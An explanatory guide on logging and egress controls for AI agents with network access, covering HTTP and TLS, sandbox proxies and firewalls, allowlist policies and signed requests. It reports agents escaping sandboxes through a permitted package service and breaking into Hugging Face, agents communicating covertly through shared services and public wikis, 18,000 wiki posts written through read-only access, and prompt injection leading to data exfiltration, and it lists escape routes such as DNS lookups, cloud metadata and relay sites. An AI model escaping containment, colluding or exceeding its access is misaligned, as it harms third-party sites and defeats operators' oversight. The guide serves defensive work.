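# Logging and egress controls for AI agents with network access: labelled traffic, records of reached hosts and cached web content

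## What does a website receive when an AI agent makes a request?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a command shell or a function that fetches a page. Many of these tools send requests to computers that belong to other people, and the organisation that runs the agent, its operator, is responsible for this traffic. Egress is network traffic that leaves an environment, and egress controls are the rules and tools an operator uses to limit where an agent's traffic goes and what it carries. The operator also needs to log the traffic, since somebody may ask months later which computers the agent contacted.

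AI agents use the same protocols as every other program on the web. HTTP (Hypertext Transfer Protocol) defines the format of requests and responses, and TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts them in transit. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's technical standards, publishes both. HTTP does not require a human user, and *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke) applies the term "user agent" to any program that starts a request, including web-crawling robots, bathroom scales and light bulbs. An AI agent's browser or download tool is also a user agent in this older sense.

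### One request, there and back

Suppose someone about to buy a house asks an agent whether the street floods. The model outputs a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its inputs, here the address of a page. Ordinary software around the model reads the tool call and runs the tool, so the model itself doesn't open a connection.

The page's address contains a host, which is the named server that should receive the request (data.example.org, say), and a path, which picks out one resource on that server. A query may follow the path after a question mark. The tool looks up the host in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and gets back a numerical IP address. It then opens a connection to that IP address, sets up encryption and sends the request, which is the sequence that Fielding and colleagues give for any address beginning with "https".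 An invented request for the flood records might look like this:

```
GET /floods?town=Millford&street=Weir+Lane HTTP/1.1
Host: data.example.org
User-Agent: ExampleAgent/2.1
From: agent-admin@operator.example
Accept-Language: cy, en
Cookie: session=8c1f02
```

The first line contains the method (GET), the path with its query, and the protocol version. The lines below it are headers, each with a name and a value. Some requests also have a body, which is content after the headers, but this request has none.

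| Part | Content | Identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Path and query | Flood records for one street | The task, and indirectly the user |
| Host | The site that should answer | Only the destination |
| User-Agent | Product name and version | The software |
| From | A contact address | The operator |
| Accept-Language | Welsh first, then English | The user, weakly |
| Cookie | A token from an earlier visit | The user, or at least a returning browser |

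The website also receives the IP address the connection comes from. Depending on where the tool runs, that address may point to the operator, a cloud company or somebody's home.

The two headers that identify the software and the operator rest on the sender's honesty. Fielding and colleagues discourage programs from borrowing another product's name in the User-Agent header, but any program can do it. They recommend that robots send a valid From header, so that a site with a problem can reach the person responsible, and in the same passage they advise servers against using it for access control. (Signed requests, which carry a cryptographic signature that the website can check, are a newer answer to this weakness.)

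Other parts of a request can also reveal information about the user. An Authorization header contains credentials for an account. A Referer header (misspelt in the standard) gives the address of the page where the client found the link, which may be an internal page. Even without cookies, a site can often recognise a returning client by its combination of headers and connection details, a technique known as fingerprinting. Fielding and colleagues single out language preferences as a privacy risk because the languages a user lists can correlate strongly with their ethnic group.

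The query poses the greatest privacy risk. Servers, proxies and browsers routinely log or display full addresses, so the standard advises against putting anything sensitive in them. An agent increases the risk because the model may build the query from anything the user has told it. In the example, the flood site's owner now has a record that somebody was interested in Weir Lane.

The response contains a status code (200 for success, 403 for a refusal), headers and usually some content. The tool turns the content into text or an image and passes it to the model as the tool result. A response can also redirect the client to a different address, and many tools follow redirects automatically, so a single tool call may reach a host that the agent did not request.

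HTTP is stateless, which means a server can interpret each request without reference to any other. The website therefore receives separate requests from the agent and records most of them in an access log. The user's instructions and the model's reasoning stay in the transcript, the record of the run that the operator or the provider may keep. A site owner who finds something odd in the log has no direct way to trace it to the run that caused it.

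### GET and POST

The method indicates what kind of action the client wants. With GET, the client requests a current copy of whatever the address identifies. With POST, it asks the server to process the content in the body according to the resource's own rules. Fielding and colleagues give the examples of submitting a form, posting a message to a bulletin board, creating a new resource and adding data to an existing one. The standard classes GET, HEAD (GET without the content), OPTIONS and TRACE as "safe", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server.

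An operator cannot ensure that an agent only reads by permitting GET and forbidding POST. The definition of GET concerns what the client asks for, and a badly built site may do something else. Fielding and colleagues mention editing software that deletes a page when someone opens an address ending in "do=delete". They make the site's owner responsible for preventing this and hold that the client is not accountable for side effects it did not request. That is reasonable for a crawler that follows every link blindly, but less convincing for an agent that has read the word "delete" on the page and chosen the link for that reason. A GET request can also carry private data out in its query, so a ban on POST limits data leaks but does not prevent them.

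### What encryption hides

Someone who watches the network between the tool and the website sees much less than the website does. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, says the protocol should prove the server's identity, let only the two ends read the data, and detect any tampering on the way. The client opens the handshake with a ClientHello message, which lists the protocol versions and ciphers it supports and normally contains its share of a key exchange. The server replies with its own share, both sides compute the same keys, and they encrypt everything from that point on. The server then proves its identity with a certificate. The client normally sends the request only after this, so the observer cannot read the method, path, headers or body.

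The host name is usually not encrypted. The client sends the ClientHello before any keys exist, and this message normally contains the name in plain text, because one machine may serve many sites and has to present the right certificate. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues), which the IETF published in March 2026, describes how a client can encrypt the real ClientHello with a key published by the hosting provider and place it inside an innocuous outer one. An observer can then tell which provider the client is using, but not which of the provider's similarly configured sites it is contacting. This works only if both client and provider support it. An unencrypted DNS lookup still reveals the name, as does an IP address that belongs to a single site.

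TLS also leaves the length and timing of the data visible. Rescorla notes that an observer can exploit these most easily when there are few possible messages to tell apart, as with a video server that has a fixed catalogue. Applications can add padding, but this reduces speed and increases traffic.

Equipment that only watches encrypted traffic can record IP addresses, times, volumes and, in most cases, hosts. To record paths or remove a cookie, an operator has to work where the data is readable, either in the tool itself or in a forward proxy, a server that makes the agent's outgoing requests and can inspect them. At the receiving end, many sites use a hosting company that decrypts traffic for them, and that company can read a request before the site's owner does.

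### Three forms of access

Agents reach the web in three main ways, and the operator's view differs a good deal between them.

A fetcher that the model provider runs, such as the one documented in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, is the narrowest option. The tool call contains an address, and Anthropic's service retrieves the page and returns the text with a time stamp. The developer who built the agent sees the tool call and the result, but the developer's own network equipment records no visit to the site, because the agent's environment never connected to it. Developers can cap the number of fetches and set a list of permitted or forbidden domains, but not both in the same request. The provider controls the headers. Anthropic also restricts the tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or an earlier search result, so that the model cannot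 make up an address with private data inside it. The company still warns that some risk of leaks remains and that publishers may keep any parameters in the addresses they receive. The tool cannot handle pages that need JavaScript to display, and it may return a stored copy instead of the current page.

A browser controlled by an agent can do nearly everything a person's browser can. It runs the scripts on a page, which send further requests, often to hosts that aren't in the model's instructions. It keeps cookies, and if the user has logged in somewhere, the agent acts with the user's account. The transcript shows clicks, typed text and screenshots, but the requests behind a click appear only in the browser's records or at a proxy. Whoever runs the machine is therefore best placed to observe and restrict those requests. That may be the provider, the operator or the user. If the browser runs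 on the user's laptop, the operator may have little control over the network.

An agent with a shell and open network access can run any program that sends traffic, including programs it writes itself. Each program sets its own headers, and the traffic need not be HTTP. A command to install a software package may contact several hosts that neither the user nor the model has named, and a ten-line script can send thousands of requests while the transcript shows a single command. Reading the transcript is therefore a poor control, and the effective one is at the boundary of the environment. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes such a boundary for Codex, the company's coding agent. Customers switch access on or off for each environment, choose an allowlist of permitted domains (empty, a preset of common software sources, or everything), and can restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS.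 According to the documentation's Chinese edition, *智能体互联网访问*, access is off by default while the agent works, but the setup scripts that run beforehand can still download files.

### Four harms and four practices

Operators control this traffic mainly to prevent four harms. Private data may leave the environment without permission (exfiltration). The agent may damage third parties by submitting false forms, changing records or sending more requests than a small site can handle. A web page may contain hostile instructions, which the model may follow as if its user had written them (prompt injection). Finally, an agent being tested may find the answers on the web, in which case its score measures how well it searches.

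These harms combine, as in OpenAI's example of a bug report whose hidden instruction leads a coding agent to send the latest change in a private project to an attacker's server. Willison (2026) discusses a hole that the researcher Ayush Paul found in the protections of Anthropic's fetcher, and observes that one tool can both read the hostile instructions and send the data out in the addresses it visits.

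Four practices respond to them:

- Labelling means that the agent's requests state which software sent them and who operates it, so that websites can recognise the traffic and complain to the right people.
- A host-keyed log is a record of agent traffic indexed by host, in which one lookup shows every run that contacted a given site.
- An identity-stripping fetcher retrieves pages for the agent and removes cookies, credentials and other identifying data from the request.
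- Cached content is a store of earlier responses from which the agent can read pages without any contact with the live site.

An operator can both label a request and strip user data from it, because the two practices apply to different lines of the request. The operator can keep User-Agent and From, which identify the software and the organisation, and drop the cookie and the language preference, which concern the user. The query is harder to strip because the site needs some of it to find the page. All four practices also depend on a controlled exit from the agent's environment, since a request that leaves by another route may carry no label and appear in no log.

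## How can an operator make all of an agent's traffic leave by one controlled route?

To give the traffic a single exit, an operator runs the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment (usually a container or a virtual machine) with its own files, programs and network connection. A forward proxy runs outside the sandbox, and the operator sets up the network so that the sandbox can reach only the proxy.

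An operator needs both a firewall and a proxy that decrypts traffic. The firewall accepts or drops packets by address and port, so it can block traffic that bypasses the proxy, but it cannot distinguish downloads from uploads. The proxy can, but without the firewall it controls only the programs that use it.

### Building the sandbox

*How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by simedw, describes in detail the system that the AI company V7 runs in production. It begins with the usual way of directing programs to a proxy, which is to put the proxy's address in HTTP_PROXY or HTTPS_PROXY. These are environment variables, named settings that a program receives when it starts. Most software, including most download tools, package installers and model providers' own libraries, then sends its web requests to that address, but nothing forces a program to do so. A short script can connect directly,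 and an agent may well write one without any hostile purpose, because its last attempt failed and this is the obvious next thing to try.

A private network is the first real barrier. Docker, a common program for running containers, can create an internal network whose members can reach each other but have no route to the outside world. The sandbox joins only this network, while the proxy joins both it and a second network with internet access. Direct connections from the sandbox then fail, but other routes may stay open:

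| Route | Risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookups | Docker's built-in resolver still answers, and lookups can carry data out | Remove the resolver and drop lookup traffic |
| The underlying machine | The sandbox can contact services on the computer that runs it | Block everything except the proxy's port |
| Neighbouring containers | The sandbox can contact anything else on the same network | Permit one address and one port |
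| IPv6 | Firewall rules for the older IPv4 addresses do not apply to it | Turn it off |
| Cloud metadata service | It may supply credentials for the operator's cloud account | Give the sandbox no route to it, and make the proxy refuse internal addresses |

V7 closes these routes with firewall rules on the underlying machine. The firewall examines packets after they have left the sandbox, below the application layer, so it makes no difference which program sent them or how the agent has configured it. Each run gets a virtual network with its own list of permitted destinations, and that list has exactly one entry, the proxy's address and port. For outgoing packets the rules apply roughly in this order:

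1. Accept packets that belong to a connection already open.
2. Drop ICMP (the protocol behind the ping command) and UDP (which carries most name lookups).
3. Drop new connections above a set rate or number.
4. Accept new connections to the proxy.
5. Log and drop everything else.

A bandwidth limit on each virtual network prevents one runaway agent from using the whole connection. V7 keeps the environment variables so that ordinary software can find the proxy without further configuration. Security does not depend on these variables, because a program that ignores them gets no connection.

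A program that uses a proxy can work with DNS turned off inside the sandbox, because it passes the host's name to the proxy, which looks it up. The sandbox needs only one fixed entry, giving the proxy's own address, though some clients also need a setting that stops them from trying the lookup first.

Lookups should move to the proxy for two reasons. First, a lookup is itself an outgoing message that may reach a server run by the domain's owner, so a series of lookups can carry data out without any web connection. Second, the lookup determines which machine receives the request. If the sandbox did the lookup, the proxy might approve a permitted name while the connection went somewhere else. V7's proxy therefore resolves the name, checks the resulting address and uses that address for the whole connection.

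The address check matters most on cloud machines. Many of them can query a metadata service that describes the machine and may give out temporary credentials for the operator's account. This service has a fixed internal address (169.254.169.254 on Amazon's cloud). The firewall blocks the sandbox from reaching it, but the proxy may still be able to, and would do so for the agent if a permitted name resolved to that address. V7's proxy rejects every name that resolves to a non-public address.

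OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, makes the same check after its policy has approved a connection. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, an operator can allow specific private addresses, such as an internal database's, but the range that contains the metadata address stays blocked whatever the policy permits. *Security Best Practices*, an earlier version of the same guidance, warns that without this protection a misconfigured policy could expose metadata services and internal databases.

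These controls work only if the agent cannot change the rules. simedw's design requires a sandbox with no administrator rights over the network and no access to the host machine's firewall. OpenShell runs the agent's programs as an unprivileged user and refuses to run them as root, the Linux account with full control of the system. Sandboxes can still be misconfigured, so an operator also has to test them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent evaluations found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

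### Host names only, or the whole request

When a program requests an encrypted page through a proxy, it first sends the proxy a CONNECT request with the host and port. A proxy that does not decrypt traffic uses the host and port to accept or refuse the request. If it accepts, it relays encrypted data in both directions until one side closes the connection. Such a proxy can enforce a list of hosts and record the host, the time and the volume of data. It cannot distinguish GET from POST, or a public code repository from a private one on the same site.

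A decrypting proxy takes the place of the website in the TLS handshake. The client accepts this only if it trusts the proxy's certificate, so the operator creates a private certificate authority and installs it as trusted inside the sandbox. The proxy then generates a certificate for each host as needed. One encrypted connection runs from the client to the proxy and another from the proxy to the website. The proxy decrypts the request between them, so it can check the method, path, query, headers and body. It can also alter them, so an operator can use it to remove a cookie or label traffic from programs that set their own headers. V7 uses mitmproxy, an open-source proxy that lets the operator write such rules in Python.

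| | Host names only | Decryption |
|---|---|---|
| What the proxy can check | Host and port | Host, port, method, path, query, headers and body |
| What it can change | Nothing inside the request | Labels, cookies, credentials and content |
| Setup inside the sandbox | Proxy address | Proxy address and a trusted certificate for every client |
| What a break-in at the proxy exposes | A record of hosts and times | The contents of traffic, and any keys the proxy holds |

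Decryption also lets an operator keep credentials away from the agent. V7 puts placeholder keys in the sandbox so that programs start normally, and the proxy replaces them with the real keys on the way out. An agent that never receives a key cannot leak it directly. Each run also has a short-lived token, which the proxy uses to identify the customer the run belongs to and what the run may do. One proxy can therefore apply different rules to different runs and record which run made each request.

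Certificates are the most tedious part of the setup. Different programming languages and tools look for trusted certificates in different places, and simedw lists five environment variables that V7 has to set. If one is missing, some client will report a certificate error. The quick fix, which an agent can easily find, is to turn off certificate checking in that client. This doesn't necessarily open a way out of the sandbox, but the agent may put the same setting in code it writes for its user, where nothing else protects the connection.

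Other clients fail even when the certificates are set up correctly. Some applications use certificate pinning, which means they accept only particular certificates and reject the proxy's. Some servers require the client to present its own certificate, which the proxy does not normally have. OpenShell has a setting that skips decryption for one endpoint (a host and port), but the proxy then cannot read that endpoint's traffic and can control it only by name. Long streamed responses can also fail. V7 found that when a connection to a model provider died in the middle of an answer, the agent's software kept waiting. By default, Linux takes about two hours to detect a dead connection, and it does so only if the program has enabled the check, so V7 changed the proxy's settings to detect one within seconds.

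The most serious drawback of a decrypting proxy is that it concentrates secrets in one place. It handles passwords, session cookies and private documents in readable form, and in V7's arrangement it also obtains the real keys. An attacker who controlled the proxy could read everything, and anyone who stole the private authority's signing key could impersonate any website to clients that trust that authority. Placeholder keys move the risk from many sandboxes to one machine, which is worthwhile if the operator protects that machine well and stores as little of the readable traffic as possible.

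Not every connection justifies decryption. Checking hostnames works reasonably well for a program that downloads packages from two fixed hosts. Decryption is much easier to justify when the agent is allowed to read from a host but not write to it, or when the host holds content from many people, as GitHub does.

### Default deny and the allowlist

Under default deny, the proxy refuses every destination that the operator has not put on an allowlist. The alternative, a list of forbidden destinations, requires the operator to anticipate every harmful site, which is impractical when an agent can look for new ones.

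Allowlists differ mainly in how much of a request they cover. Codex cloud and OpenShell are far apart in this respect:

| | Codex cloud | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|
| Before any configuration | No internet access for the agent | A built-in default policy, with everything else blocked |
| Destination | Domain | Host and port |
| Method | All methods, or GET, HEAD and OPTIONS only | A separate choice for each endpoint and path |
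| Path and query | No documented setting | Patterns for both |
| Calling program | No documented setting | A list of programs for each group of endpoints |

Codex's settings are quick to understand, which has some value because people make fewer mistakes with a short form than with a long policy file. However, OpenAI documents the restriction on HTTP methods as a single setting for the whole environment, so an operator can't let an agent file bug reports on one site while limiting it to reading from the others.

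OpenShell can make that distinction. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that each block of a policy pairs a set of endpoints with the programs that may contact them, and a connection must match both in the same block. The package installer can therefore reach PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, without being able to reach GitHub. If an endpoint has no stated protocol, the proxy permits the connection and checks nothing inside it, which NVIDIA calls passthrough. If the operator marks the endpoint as "rest" (an ordinary web interface for programs), the proxy decrypts the traffic and compares each request with a list of methods and paths. The "read-only" preset permits GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. OpenShell rejects a policy that asks for this inspection but contains no rules for it, so an unfinished entry cannot silently permit everything.

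### One policy and four requests

Return to the agent that looks up flood records for a house buyer. Suppose it uses curl, a common download program, to fetch the records, and pip, the standard installer for Python packages, to install software that will draw a map. An invented policy in OpenShell's format might look like this:

```yaml
network_policies:
  flood_records:
    name: flood-records
    endpoints:
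      - host: data.example.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/floods"
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
  python_packages:
    name: python-packages
    endpoints:
      - host: files.pythonhosted.org
        port: 443
      - host: pypi.org
        port: 443
    binaries:
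      - path: /usr/bin/pip
```

Port 443 is the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and "binaries" are the programs that may use the endpoints. Four requests arrive at the proxy:

| Program | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| curl | GET data.example.org/floods?town=Millford | Permitted |
| curl | POST data.example.org/corrections | Refused |
| curl | GET pypi.org/simple/ | Refused |
| pip | POST pypi.org/upload | Permitted |

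For the GET request to the flood site, the proxy identifies the calling program and finds a block that contains both curl and data.example.org. It looks up the host's address and confirms that it is public. Then it decrypts the request, finds GET and /floods in the rules, and forwards it. The policy places no limit on the query, so the model could put private details there. OpenShell can match query values against patterns, so an operator could restrict the town to a few names, but a street name can be almost anything.

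The attempt to submit a correction to the flood records passes the same checks on program, host and address. The proxy blocks it only after decrypting the request, because no rule allows POST. A proxy that could read only host names would have let it through.

The proxy refuses curl's request to PyPI because the policy allows only pip to reach that host. Limiting a host to certain programs is useful, but how much it restricts an agent depends on what those programs can do. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* allows Node.js, which runs JavaScript, to use certain endpoints. An agent can write JavaScript, and a proxy that identifies programs by their location on disk would identify the agent's script as Node.js.

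pip doesn't need to upload anything to install packages, but the proxy allows its POST request. The policy states no protocol for the PyPI endpoints, so the proxy checks only the program, host and port, not the HTTP method. To prevent uploads, an operator would have to add inspection and the read-only preset. A request from any program to a host outside the policy would fail immediately.

### Tool servers and other exits

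Many agents also use tool servers, which are separate programs that offer functions such as a database search or a calendar. These often run on other machines and contact websites from their own networks, so their requests never pass through the sandbox's firewall. The proxy records only the agent's call to the tool server. If a tool will fetch any address the agent sends, the agent effectively has open web access.

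Traffic from tool servers therefore needs to leave by the same route. GitLab (2026) groups tool servers with hosted sandboxes and the machines that build and test code automatically, because all of these execute code behind a list of permitted destinations (an allowlist). An operator can send a tool server's traffic through the same proxy, give the server its own allowlist, and have it pass on an identifier for the run. Without that identifier, the records would show only that the tool server had contacted a site for some agent.

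When the model provider runs the fetcher, the operator cannot make its traffic leave by the controlled route. The best available measure is to give the fetcher a domain list that matches the proxy's. Codex cloud's setup scripts also fall outside the agent's allowlist, and OpenShell sends calls to the model to a special internal address with its own configuration. An operator has to account for each of these exceptions before claiming that all traffic leaves by one route.

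### Permitted services with reach of their own

An allowlist entry gives the agent access to one service, and possibly to everything that service can contact. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in a test of hacking ability escaped their sandboxes through a permitted package service that had its own internet access, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that the service also did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents that should have been isolated from one another could communicate through it.

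A package service of this kind is ordinary good practice. It stores software from public sources inside the operator's network, so sandboxes do not need to contact those sources themselves. But the service must fetch any package it does not already have from the internet, and the sandbox's firewall detects only a connection to a permitted machine.

An agent can also reach blocked sites through public websites that it is allowed to visit. Some of these sites act as relays, meaning they contact another site on the requester's behalf, as a page translator does. Any relay on the allowlist weakens the rest of the list. Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes agents that tried and failed to fetch data from other websites through the foundation's public note-taking tool. The foundation believes OpenAI operated these agents. Few operators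 who allow access to an encyclopedia would think to check whether its note-taking tool could be used this way.

OpenAI has since put two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster of machines. Its technical report also says that OpenAI now bars these workloads from "direct or transitive Internet access", where transitive means through another service. They may use only a service that supplies cached web content. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other supporting services they can still reach, and it has removed the package service from the affected environment.

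An operator without OpenAI's resources can apply the same reasoning to each entry on the list. If a listed service will fetch an address that the agent supplies, the service's own outgoing traffic needs a default-deny rule. A package service could be allowed to contact only three public sources, or it could hold a fixed set of packages that a person has loaded in advance and need no internet access. If many agents share a service, giving each run separate credentials and storage makes it harder for the agents to leave data for one another. An operator can't realistically expect a service to have no flaws, but these measures reduce what a flawed one can reach.

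### Methods that read and methods that write

Between May and July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote about 18,000 posts through web access that was supposed to be read-only, according to the researchers behind collusion.wiki. Most of the posts were on an old German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident after press reports (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

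Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, attributes the failure to an assumption that GET requests cannot update data. Some older web software breaks this assumption because it uses the same function to read values from the address and from submitted forms, so it cannot tell which it has received. Later frameworks mostly keep the two separate. Django, a widely used web framework, originally had a combined function and finished removing it in 2015, but old sites can stay online for decades.

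How much a method rule protects therefore depends on which sites the agent can reach. Restricting the agent to GET will probably prevent most changes if the allowlist contains four well-maintained services. If the agent may read the whole web, however, some sites will accept changes by GET, and the operator cannot practically find them all. An operator whose agent needs to read widely has more reason to consider stored copies, which the agent can read without contacting the live site.

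Method rules can also block reading, because some reads require POST. Git, the program most developers use to track changes in code, sends a POST request when it downloads a repository over the web. OpenShell's default policy permits these download requests on GitHub but leaves uploads disabled. In Codex cloud, these downloads will probably fail if a customer restricts the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS.

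GraphQL, a query language that many web services offer, causes a similar problem because programs commonly send both queries and changes to a single address by POST. OpenShell can read the content of a GraphQL request and apply separate rules to queries and mutations (changes). The operator still has to review the names of individual operations because each service defines its own.

### How long should the list be?

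A long allowlist offers little protection. Codex cloud's preset for common dependencies contains 71 domains, including github.com, google.com, azure.com and sourceforge.net. Most are there because building software requires downloads from many places. But several of these companies let anyone open an account and store data, so an agent that followed hostile instructions could send private code to an attacker's account without leaving the list. The restriction to three HTTP methods makes this harder, though data can still leave in a query. simedw writes that "Bad rules still leak data", and the proxy only provides one place to define them.

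A short allowlist breaks tasks. A package may come from one host and its documentation from another, and an installer may need a third that the operator doesn't know about. OpenAI tells customers to expect some trial and error. NVIDIA recommends starting with an initial policy, watching the log of refused connections and adding what is missing. The log records the host, port, program and reason for each refusal, which is usually enough to write the new rule. Someone has to check why the agent tried to reach each refused host before adding it, because adding them all would eventually make the allowlist long.

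NemoClaw, another NVIDIA product that runs on OpenShell, intercepts an agent's request to an unlisted destination and asks the operator to approve or refuse it, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. This works for a developer who is already at the screen, but much less well for a thousand overnight runs. People who receive many such prompts also tend to approve them without much thought.

OpenShell also lets an agent propose changes to its own network rules. A program called a policy prover checks each proposal using formal verification, which means mathematically proving what the new rules would permit. According to NVIDIA, it flags changes that would add an HTTP method, let a credential work in more places or open a path to cloud metadata, and flagged changes cannot be approved automatically. This catches rules that permit more than their author realised, but it cannot establish that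 a newly permitted service is harmless, because that depends on software outside the policy.

OpenShell applies changes to the network rules while the sandbox is running, starting with the next connection or the next request it can inspect. It does not interrupt a raw stream that is already open, such as a WebSocket (a long-lived two-way connection). An operator who removes a host because something has gone wrong should therefore also stop the sandbox.

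## Can websites recognise an agent by the label on its requests?

A proxy's rules protect other people's websites, but the owners of those sites cannot inspect the rules and see only the requests and any labels on them.

An operator can label traffic with a name in the User-Agent header, a published list of IP addresses, or a cryptographic signature. Anyone can forge the name with one line of code. Forging an IP address takes more effort, and forging a signature requires the operator's private key.

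### Names in the User-Agent header

In March 2026, Google began to introduce the name Google-Agent for agents that run on its servers and act at a user's request, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026). The User-Agent header is mostly the text that an ordinary Chrome browser sends, but Google adds the agent's name and the address of a page that explains it. This mixture is practical because an agent that uses a real browser may need to present itself as that browser for pages to display properly, even when its operator wants sites to tell its traffic apart (Meunier and Major, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026).

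A small operator can do the same by adding a label such as "ExampleAgent/2.1 (+operator.example/agent)" to its requests. The page at that address should explain what the agent is for, how to refuse it and who answers complaints.

Amazon's Buy for Me agent, which buys goods from other companies' sites, has a recognisable name, but Known Agents' *What is AmazonBuyForMe?* notes that Amazon publishes no method for verifying it. A site owner who finds that name in a log therefore has some evidence that the agent made the request, but no published way to confirm it.

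### Published addresses and reverse lookup

A site can check the name against the IP address the request came from. Google publishes the IP ranges that Google-Agent uses, so a request with that name from any other address is probably forged.

A site can also use reverse lookup, which turns the visitor's IP address into a name. The site checks that the name belongs to the operator's domain, then looks up the name to confirm that it leads back to the same IP address. The last step is necessary because whoever controls an IP address can give it any reverse name, including one that ends in google.com, but only Google can make a google.com name lead back to that address.

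An operator whose agents already share one proxy can easily publish the proxy's addresses, because there are only a few. But most operators rent their addresses from a cloud company, which publishes them as its own. The operator then publishes some of them again, and Meunier and Major observe that little ties this second list to the business renting the machines. Buying a dedicated block is expensive and requires specialist knowledge, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from an earlier owner. The method also fails for an agent on the user's own computer, because its requests come from a home or office connection.

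### How a signed request works

HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024, lets a client sign chosen parts of a request with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is adapting this standard for automated traffic. The group's current draft, by Meunier and Major, is dated September 2026 and may still change.

Here is the flood-records request again, with an invented operator's signature:

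```
GET /floods?town=Millford&street=Weir+Lane HTTP/1.1
Host: data.example.org
User-Agent: ExampleAgent/2.1 (+operator.example/agent)
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
  "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796428800;
  expires=1796432400;keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0...:
```

Signature-Agent tells the site where to find the operator's public keys. Signature-Input lists the signed parts, which here are the host ("@authority"), the method, the path and the Signature-Agent header itself. It also contains the times at which the signature was created and expires, in seconds since 1970, and a short code derived from the key. The last header holds the signature. The site, or the hosting company that handles its traffic, then checks the request:

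1. It reads the three headers. If it cannot make sense of them, it may reply with status code 400, for a malformed request.
2. It checks the tag and confirms that the signature has not expired.
3. It looks in its cache for keys that it has already downloaded from the address in Signature-Agent. If it has none, it downloads the key directory, a small file at a fixed path on that host (/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory).
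4. It picks the key that matches the code in "keyid".
5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request as it arrived and tests the signature against it with the public key.

The site must look for the key only among those published at the address given in Signature-Agent. If it searched every key it had collected, an impostor could sign with its own key, give another company's address in Signature-Agent and pass the check. The company would have no way to notice, because nobody would have contacted its directory.

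The download in step 3 carries a small risk because a stranger has chosen the address. Meunier and Major recommend a size limit, a timeout and a refusal to contact private addresses, and they forbid the site to follow redirects. V7's proxy also refuses to contact private addresses when it looks up names for an agent. Checking takes some time, so Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer first, verify the signature afterwards and apply any penalty to the sender's later requests.

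Meunier and Major distinguish three results. A request is verified if every check passes, invalid if a check fails, and unverified if the site could not obtain the key, perhaps because the operator's directory was offline. An unverified request is not evidence of bad intent, and neither is an unsigned one, since most requests on the web carry no signature.

### Copied signatures and stolen keys

Someone who obtains a signed request can send its signature again until it expires. What they can do with it depends on which parts the operator signed:

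| Signed parts | Possible reuse before expiry |
|---|---|
| Host | Any method, path or body on that host |
| Host, method and path | The same method and path, with a different query or body |
| Method, full address and a digest of the body | The same request again |

The draft requires the signature to cover only the host or the full address, together with the Signature-Agent entry. In the flood example, a copied signature could be used for an hour to request any street in the records. It would not work on another site, so a malicious site that receives a signed request cannot use it to impersonate the agent elsewhere. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An operator can also add a nonce, a number meant for one use, but this helps only if the site keeps a record of the numbers it has received.

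In August 2025, Willison examined the headers that ChatGPT's agent sent and found that OpenAI was already signing more than the minimum. OpenAI signed the host, method, path and Signature-Agent header, added a nonce and set the signature to expire after one hour. The agent's User-Agent header was an ordinary Chrome string, so a site that checked only that header would have treated the agent as a human visitor.

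A stolen private key is harder to deal with because the draft has no means of revoking one. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but each site continues to accept it until the site's cached copy of the directory expires, which takes up to a day with the cache setting in the draft's example. An operator with a decrypting proxy should keep the signing key on the proxy, for the same reason that V7 keeps other credentials out of the sandbox. The proxy then has to sign each request as its last step, because any later change to a signed part invalidates the signature.

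Few site owners will write this code themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which protect or host large numbers of sites, verify its signatures automatically. Cloudflare's settings list the same traffic as "dots, OpenAI" in one place and "ChatGPT Operator" in another.

### Cloudflare Browser Run

Browser Run, a Cloudflare service that runs browsers in the cloud for developers' programs, labels requests automatically. According to Cloudflare's *Automatic request headers*, every request carries the three signature headers and a flag showing that it came from Cloudflare's browser infrastructure. Requests also carry a unique identifier, in one of two headers depending on how the developer's program controls the browser.

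The User-Agent header is much less informative. The crawling function always sends "CloudflareBrowserRenderingCrawler/1.0". Single tasks, such as taking a screenshot, send a Chrome 119 string for Windows by default, but the developer can change it to anything. A site that relies on User-Agent names would recognise the crawler but miss most other Browser Run traffic.

The signature identifies Cloudflare, which owns the browser, not the developer whose agent uses it. Anyone who wants to complain has to send Cloudflare the request identifier and hope the company can match it to a customer. Meunier and Major describe a possible improvement in which the agent signs the request first and the remote browser adds a second signature that covers the first. The site can check each signature separately. The second proves that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that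 the agent's owner authorised the browser to act.

### Identifiers for runs and projects

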